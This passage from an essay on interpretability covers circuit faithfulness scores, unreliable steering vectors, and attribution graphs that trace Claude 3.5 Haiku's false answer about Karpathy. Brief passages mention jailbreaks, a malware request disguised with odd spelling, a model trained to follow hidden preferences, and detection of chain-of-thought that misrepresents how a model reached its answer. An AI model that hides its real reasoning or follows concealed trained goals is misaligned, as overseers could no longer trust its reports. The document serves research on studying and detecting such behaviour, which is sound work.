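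For a single prompt, the error is more informative than the ratio. Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts largely benign, which is fair for judging a circuit overall. The variation matters more when explaining one answer, because an error of 0.4 could reverse the model's choice if it only slightly preferred that answer to another.

A good score on one prompt can also mislead. The circuit of 31 connections came fairly close to the full model on its sentence, but adding more of the model made the match far worse. A small circuit can produce about the right number on one sentence by coincidence, without computing it as the model does. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest giving a circuit the worst score found among circuits of its size or larger. A researcher could also test the circuit on very similar sentences, but would have to decide which sentences count as similar.

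### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that it sometimes favours the worse circuit. They compared circuits of equal size and judged a circuit better if it gave the full model's answer more often on 100 new prompts or, for a task about years, if it gave more correct answers. Their main faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's probabilities matched the full model's on a separate 100 prompts.

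They applied four standard circuit-finding methods to four tasks in ordinary language models. The worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

Most of these mistakes were probably small. In the pairs that the score ranked wrongly, the circuit with the better score did worse by an average of only one or two percentage points. On 100 prompts, one point is one prompt, so many of the mistakes may be due to chance.

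Chance cannot explain some of Geng and colleagues' other results. In one experiment, they made circuits by swapping connections in and out of a published one, and scored them with every excluded connection set to zero instead of to its value from another prompt. On the task about years, the worse circuit then scored higher in 53% of pairs, although its answers were worse by an average of 26 points. However, they always measured the circuits' answers with excluded connections set to their values from other prompts. Part of the discrepancy therefore comes from the difference between two ways of disabling connections, neither of which reproduces the conditions inside the intact model.

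Geng and colleagues attribute this to the test conditions. The test replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model. A circuit may score well because it is robust to these replacements, even if it reproduces the model's answers less often.

To check this, they selected 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. They tried up to 50 selections of signals for each pair, but counted a correction only if it also worked on prompts not used in the search. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to these wrong rankings. It does not show how often those signals matter in general, because all 100 pairs were persistent failures.

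### Steering that moves some prompts the wrong way

Many researchers care more about changing a model's behaviour than explaining it. A common method starts with questions that have two possible answers, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not. For honesty, a question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the honest answer. Researchers record the model's activations with each answer in place, subtract one set from the other, and average the differences over many questions. The result is a steering vector, which they add to the model's activations when it answers new questions.

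Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) tested steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. They built each vector from 250 questions and tried it on 500 others. On average, steering made the desired answer more probable relative to the alternative, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets.

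Braun and colleagues ran each question with and without steering, so they observed both outcomes and could count the questions where steering had the opposite effect. Ann's trial could not provide this information. Steering worked in reverse for about a third of the questions, so we could not assume here that an exposure never does.

The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it includes even slight decreases, most of which would not change the model's answer. We would also expect a share of 50% if steering shifted the probabilities erratically, with no consistent effect on a behaviour. If the effects follow a bell curve and a third are negative, the average effect is about 0.43 standard deviations. The average is then real but small compared with the differences between questions, so we can infer little from it about what steering did to any one of them.

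Steering was more reliable when the differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. When they pointed in many directions, their average described few of the questions well. Braun and colleagues also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. Some of these vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions yet worked about equally well on average. Similar average effects are therefore not evidence that two vectors change the same thing inside the model.

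An earlier study had found part of the explanation in the format of the questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined 40 sets of questions and found that steering backfired on almost half the questions in several of them. Steering worked better for some behaviours when the desired answer was option A, and for others when it was option B. It also mattered whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". The researchers had randomly assigned these labels when they built the vectors. This balanced the labels on average but did not make steering work equally well with each one. In many sets, the labels left much of the variation unexplained.

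*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis from June 2025 that became public in 2026, gives a longer account of Braun's work. It argues that steering fails when a single direction is too simple to represent a behaviour. The thesis uses the same model and the same kind of multiple-choice questions, so it adds to the explanation but does not test whether the problem persists in newer models.

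Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the share of questions on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect could be quite different in a current model. Tan and colleagues also tested Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, a larger model from another developer, and found that largely the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in both models, which gives some reason to expect the problem in other models too.

Multiple-choice questions also make the effect unusually easy to measure, because the researcher can read the probabilities of both answers directly from the model. With free-form answers, like those in OpenAI's persona studies, the researcher would have to compare many answers to the same prompt with and without steering.

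## One false answer traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from this one answer rather than averaging over hundreds of prompts.

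Karpathy is known for his work on deep learning, so a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible guess. It is less obvious why the model guessed at all. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, it apologised and said it could not confidently name a paper.

### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the reason with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model took to produce one token of an answer. The points are mostly features, and the arrows show how much each feature strengthened or weakened another feature or the output.

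*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one. A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. The MLP layers are hard to interpret because many of their artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs using features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

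Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a "replacement model", which is easier to read but only a rough copy. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts that the original found very easy or got wrong.)

To study one prompt, they correct the copy. They run the original model on the prompt, record how far the transcoder's output is off at each point, and add the missing amounts back as fixed numbers. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine which tokens the model takes information from, fixed at their values from that run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy works in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges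 with Scale* (2026), which builds its graphs in a similar way, points out that the two models behave identically only on the given input.

In the corrected copy, the strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the source feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature with activity 4 and a weight of −0.5 therefore lowers its target's input by 2. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows, and the target becomes active only if that sum passes a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers discard those with little influence on the output and group related features by hand.

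### A familiar name and a missing apology

Lindsey and colleagues begin their proposed explanation with questions about sport. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. The graph for the start of that reply contained a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to be on by default, because features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch them on. Another group, which responds to unfamiliar names, strengthens the "can't answer" features.

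When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people and for questions with known answers were active. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, which were weaker or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball".

Several of the same "known answer" features were active for the question about Karpathy, though less strongly than for the one about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the apology, although the model could not reliably name one of his papers. The table shows how this could work, using invented figures for a "can't answer" feature that becomes active when its total input exceeds 1.

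| Person in the question | Default input | Input from "unknown name" features | Input from "known answer" features | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | +4 | +3 | 0 | 7 | Apology |
| Michael Jordan | +4 | 0 | −9 | −5 | Correct answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | +4 | +1 | −5 | 0 | False answer |
| Karpathy, with "known answer" features silenced | +4 | +3 | 0 | 7 | Apology |

On this account, the familiar name caused the false answer by removing something that would have prevented it. Asbestos may similarly contribute to a tumour by suppressing the cells that would otherwise destroy an altered cell.

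An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so causes of this kind are easy to miss. The graph for the Karpathy answer would not by itself show that an inactive "can't answer" feature mattered. Ameisen and colleagues say they found such features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, so the explanation of this one answer depended on comparisons with other answers.

### Turning the features up and down

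The graph describes the corrected copy, so its arrows are only hypotheses about Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested them by changing features in the original model.

Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Doing the same on the Batson question made it invent a paper, and the effect grew with further strengthening. Weakening these features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Underspecified". These experiments support the general claim that the features can switch guessing on and off.

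To test what caused the false answer, the researchers substantially weakened the "known answer" features on the Karpathy question itself. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. Merely damaging the model would more likely have produced nonsense than the specific response they had predicted.

The words "substantially" and "eventually" limit what this experiment shows. Lindsey and colleagues usually inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which goes further than removing it. If the apology appears only at such settings, the experiment does not show that the model would have apologised if the "known answer" features had just been inactive. They acknowledge that interesting effects required changes that were large compared with the features' original activity. They also report that strengthening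 the "unknown name" features was apparently not enough to produce a refusal on the Jordan question, and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The evidence therefore makes it likely that the familiar name contributed to the false answer. It is weaker evidence that the "known answer" features were strong enough to make the model guess when it would otherwise have apologized.

The same paper has a more specific result for a different question. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". It is hard to see why it would give that answer unless it was using the state to find the capital.

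### Insight on a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say the published cases are a biased sample of successes and capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The estimate of a quarter counts the prompts for which the researchers felt they had learned something, and their explanations for those prompts could still be wrong. It also suggests that an investigator who needs to explain a particular answer, perhaps because it harmed a customer, and can't switch to a more promising prompt as researchers can, will often get nothing useful.

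The method fails in several known ways. Because it fixes the attention patterns, it cannot show why the model took information from one token and not another. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, but the graph showed little more than Haiku copying the letter next to the right answer. It did not show how Haiku had identified that answer. In another case, the user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals. For those words, the graph consisted almost entirely of uninterpretable correction, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

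Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the results of experiments on the original model. They ranked pairs of features by predicted influence and by how much removing one feature changed the other. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse in later layers. These results are averages over many pairs, so they are weak evidence of whether a particular arrow in the Karpathy graph is right.

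Their tests of individual explanations also somewhat favour those explanations, because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once, tried the change at different layers, and typically used the layer with the largest effect. But they chose the groups and their labels before seeing the results, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to them.

Other researchers have since applied the method to more kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for single prompts in a model that handles images and text, but still relies on human experts to pick out the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce that work by grouping the features automatically. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator and warns that a graph can be internally consistent yet mispredict the original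 model. Its tests therefore remove features from the original generator rather than the copy, but only for the 86 targets in its case studies.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check whether evidence like this supports the claim researchers base on it. The paper uses Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions and illustrates it with examples about model refusals. In the last row, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

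| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals across prompts? | Someone who reads the activations can predict refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusals under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change in the activations would have produced a refusal? | That change would have produced a refusal on this run |

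As in Ann's case, evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next, because a correlation may not be causal and an average effect may be absent in a particular instance. A correct claim about one run also does not show what would happen on another prompt.

Joshi and colleagues looked at 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. A language model made the initial judgments, and people checked 43 of them against the papers, so the proportion is approximate. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to loose vocabulary more than to unreliable findings.

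Some newer work on single outputs returns to the first level. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions from supplied documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better-connected attribution graphs than answers unfaithful to the documents, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate from a graph whether an answer is faithful. The classifier could be a useful warning system, but it applies a pattern found across many answers to one new answer, and a fragmented graph may accompany an error without causing it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens of a model's written reasoning to detect reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. These graphs may also identify a suspect answer without showing what would have changed it.

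### Can rerunning the model settle a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims about models "remain largely unverifiable" without further assumptions or controlled data. This is surprising, since anyone with access to a model can rerun a prompt with one thing changed.

Joshi and colleagues follow Pearl's three-step recipe for counterfactuals. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have said if its activations at layer 5 had been those it has for "The Colosseum is in". We would first infer the background conditions that explain the actual run, then change the activations, and finally work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary experiments on activations carry out only the second step, because these experiments lack a model of how the relevant variables depend on one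 another.

The first step is the main difficulty with people. Nobody knows everything about Ann's body on the day she fell ill, so nobody can hold it fixed and take away the drug. With a language model, the background conditions are the prompt, the model's parameters, the software and any random numbers it used. If someone has recorded all of these, little remains to infer. Rerunning the model with the Colosseum activations then carries out the third step, because it gives the output those activations would have produced, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

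So "unverifiable" is too strong for a question about specific numbers inside a model, but the objection has much more force for questions about concepts. To say whether Haiku would have apologised if Karpathy's name had been unfamiliar, a researcher must make decisions that rerunning the model cannot check: which activations represent familiarity, what values they would have had, and what else would have changed with them.

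The researcher must also decide what to hold fixed. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns from the original run. If a less familiar name would have changed those patterns, their experiment measures a different effect from one that lets attention change. Courts faced a similar choice when they decided what to assume about a world with less smoking.

### The same prompt and the same random numbers

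An invented example shows how much a rerun can add. A model gives a harmful answer while a feature is active. Over many prompts, ablating the feature cuts harmful answers from 8% to 2%. The formula from the Bendectin cases then gives a probability of at least 75% that a given harmful answer would not have been harmful without the feature.

Now the researchers run this prompt thousands of times. It produces a harmful answer 60% of the time with the feature and 55% without it. The same formula gives a lower limit of 5/60, or 8%, and an upper limit of 45/60, or 75%. The general figures gave a probability between 75% and 100%. The range for this prompt is the relevant one, since the model usually gives a harmful answer to it even without the feature.

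More runs with fresh random numbers would not narrow this range. To learn about the answer the model actually gave, the researchers need to reuse the random numbers from that run.

Software often chooses a token by laying the possible tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. It then draws a random number and picks the token at that position. Suppose the user asks what to rob, and the model can reply only "bank", "jeweller" or "no".

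| Reply | Probability with the feature | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 30% | 10% |
| Jeweller | 30% | 45% |
| No | 40% | 45% |

Suppose the random number was 0.20, so the model said "bank". If the software lists the replies in the order of the table, "jeweller" covers 0.10 to 0.55 once the feature is removed. The rerun gives "jeweller", which is still harmful, so the feature made no difference to the harm. But if the software lists "no" before "jeweller", 0.20 falls in the range for "no", so the feature did make a difference.

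The probabilities and the random number are the same in both cases. Over all possible random numbers, the feature makes the difference to 8% of harmful answers with the first order and 33% with the second. The actual run used only one order, so whether the feature made the difference to that answer is a definite fact, but it depends partly on how a programmer arranged a list. The drop from 60% to 55% is a better measure of how far the feature encouraged harm on this prompt.

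When an answer has several tokens, the software draws a random number for each. After the first token that differs between the two runs, the remaining numbers apply to different texts. Reusing the numbers still gives a definite result, but saying that the two runs had the same luck no longer means much.

None of this arises if the software always picks the most probable token. Lindsey and colleagues used that setting when they tested why Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that produces toxic gas. A rerun then differs only because of the change the researchers make. But the answer might still depend on whether they set a feature to zero, to its average value, or to its value on a similar prompt.

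### What a rerun can miss

Rerunning the model with a feature ablated can make that feature seem irrelevant even if it caused the original answer, because another part of the model may act as a backup and produce the same answer. Similarly, when a hospital's mains supply fails, a generator keeps the lights on, but the mains was powering them before the failure. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Thomas McGrath and others that calls this self-repair in language models the "hydra effect". A researcher can counter it by holding possible backups at their values from the original run while ablating the feature, but has to know which parts could be backups.

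Two features can also both be active from the start, each strong enough to produce the answer alone. Removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, as with the two fires that could each have burned down the house, so researchers have to remove both to see their role. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. On the Jordan question, one route to "basketball" depended on Jordan's name and another on the word "sport". Testing combinations quickly becomes laborious, since 20 groups of features make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

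The size of a feature's contribution is therefore a poor guide to whether it decided the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to follow odd preferences, including putting chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it said "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, the features for these preferences contributed only weakly, and other routes to "chocolate" were stronger. Yet steering against those features changed the answer to "vegetables". A small contribution can decide the answer when the alternatives are close. The steering may also have been much stronger than the features' natural contribution, in which case the changed answer is weaker evidence of what caused the original one.

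The opposite mistake is to blame a feature that didn't cause the false answer. An ablation can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce, and this disruption may change its answer. Joshi and colleagues warn that an effect may depend on where the new activations came from, how the researcher inserted them, or how strong they were. For the Karpathy answer, a more natural test would give the "known answer" features the values they have on the question about Batson. If the model then apologised, the result would not depend on an extreme setting. Ablating other features by similar amounts would show whether almost any change of that size produces an apology.

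Even a well-designed experiment can be explained wrongly, because people name the features. Ameisen and colleagues admit to mislabelling several features in their work on addition, where a feature's meaning is unusually easy to check. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. A label such as "known answer" is harder to verify. If those features really responded to well-known people in technology and sport, weakening them might still produce an apology, but the reason for the model's failure would be different. Testing many more names, including some famous in other fields, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

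### Who can run the test

All of these checks require access to the model's internal activations. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private, so outsiders can explore the graphs it published but cannot repeat the experiments on Haiku. For some other models, they can build graphs with the open-source program circuit-tracer or view them on the website Neuronpedia.

An outsider investigating an answer that a commercial product gave to a customer would also need the exact version of the model, the full prompt including any hidden instructions from the company, the software settings and the random numbers. If nobody kept the random numbers, even the company can only measure how often the model gives that answer. If the company has deleted that version of the model, it cannot measure this either. As with the account data in the social media cases, the defendant may hold most of the evidence of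 what its product did.

A simpler test requires less access to the model. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses "attribution graph" to mean something different, a diagram that traces an answer back to parts of the prompt. The paper tests the diagram by blanking out the prompt's sentences, starting with those the diagram ranks as most important, and measuring how far the probability of the original answer falls. An outsider could do this with any model that reports the probabilities of given texts. For the false answer about Karpathy, the test would probably show that his name mattered, but not why it led to a guess instead of an apology.
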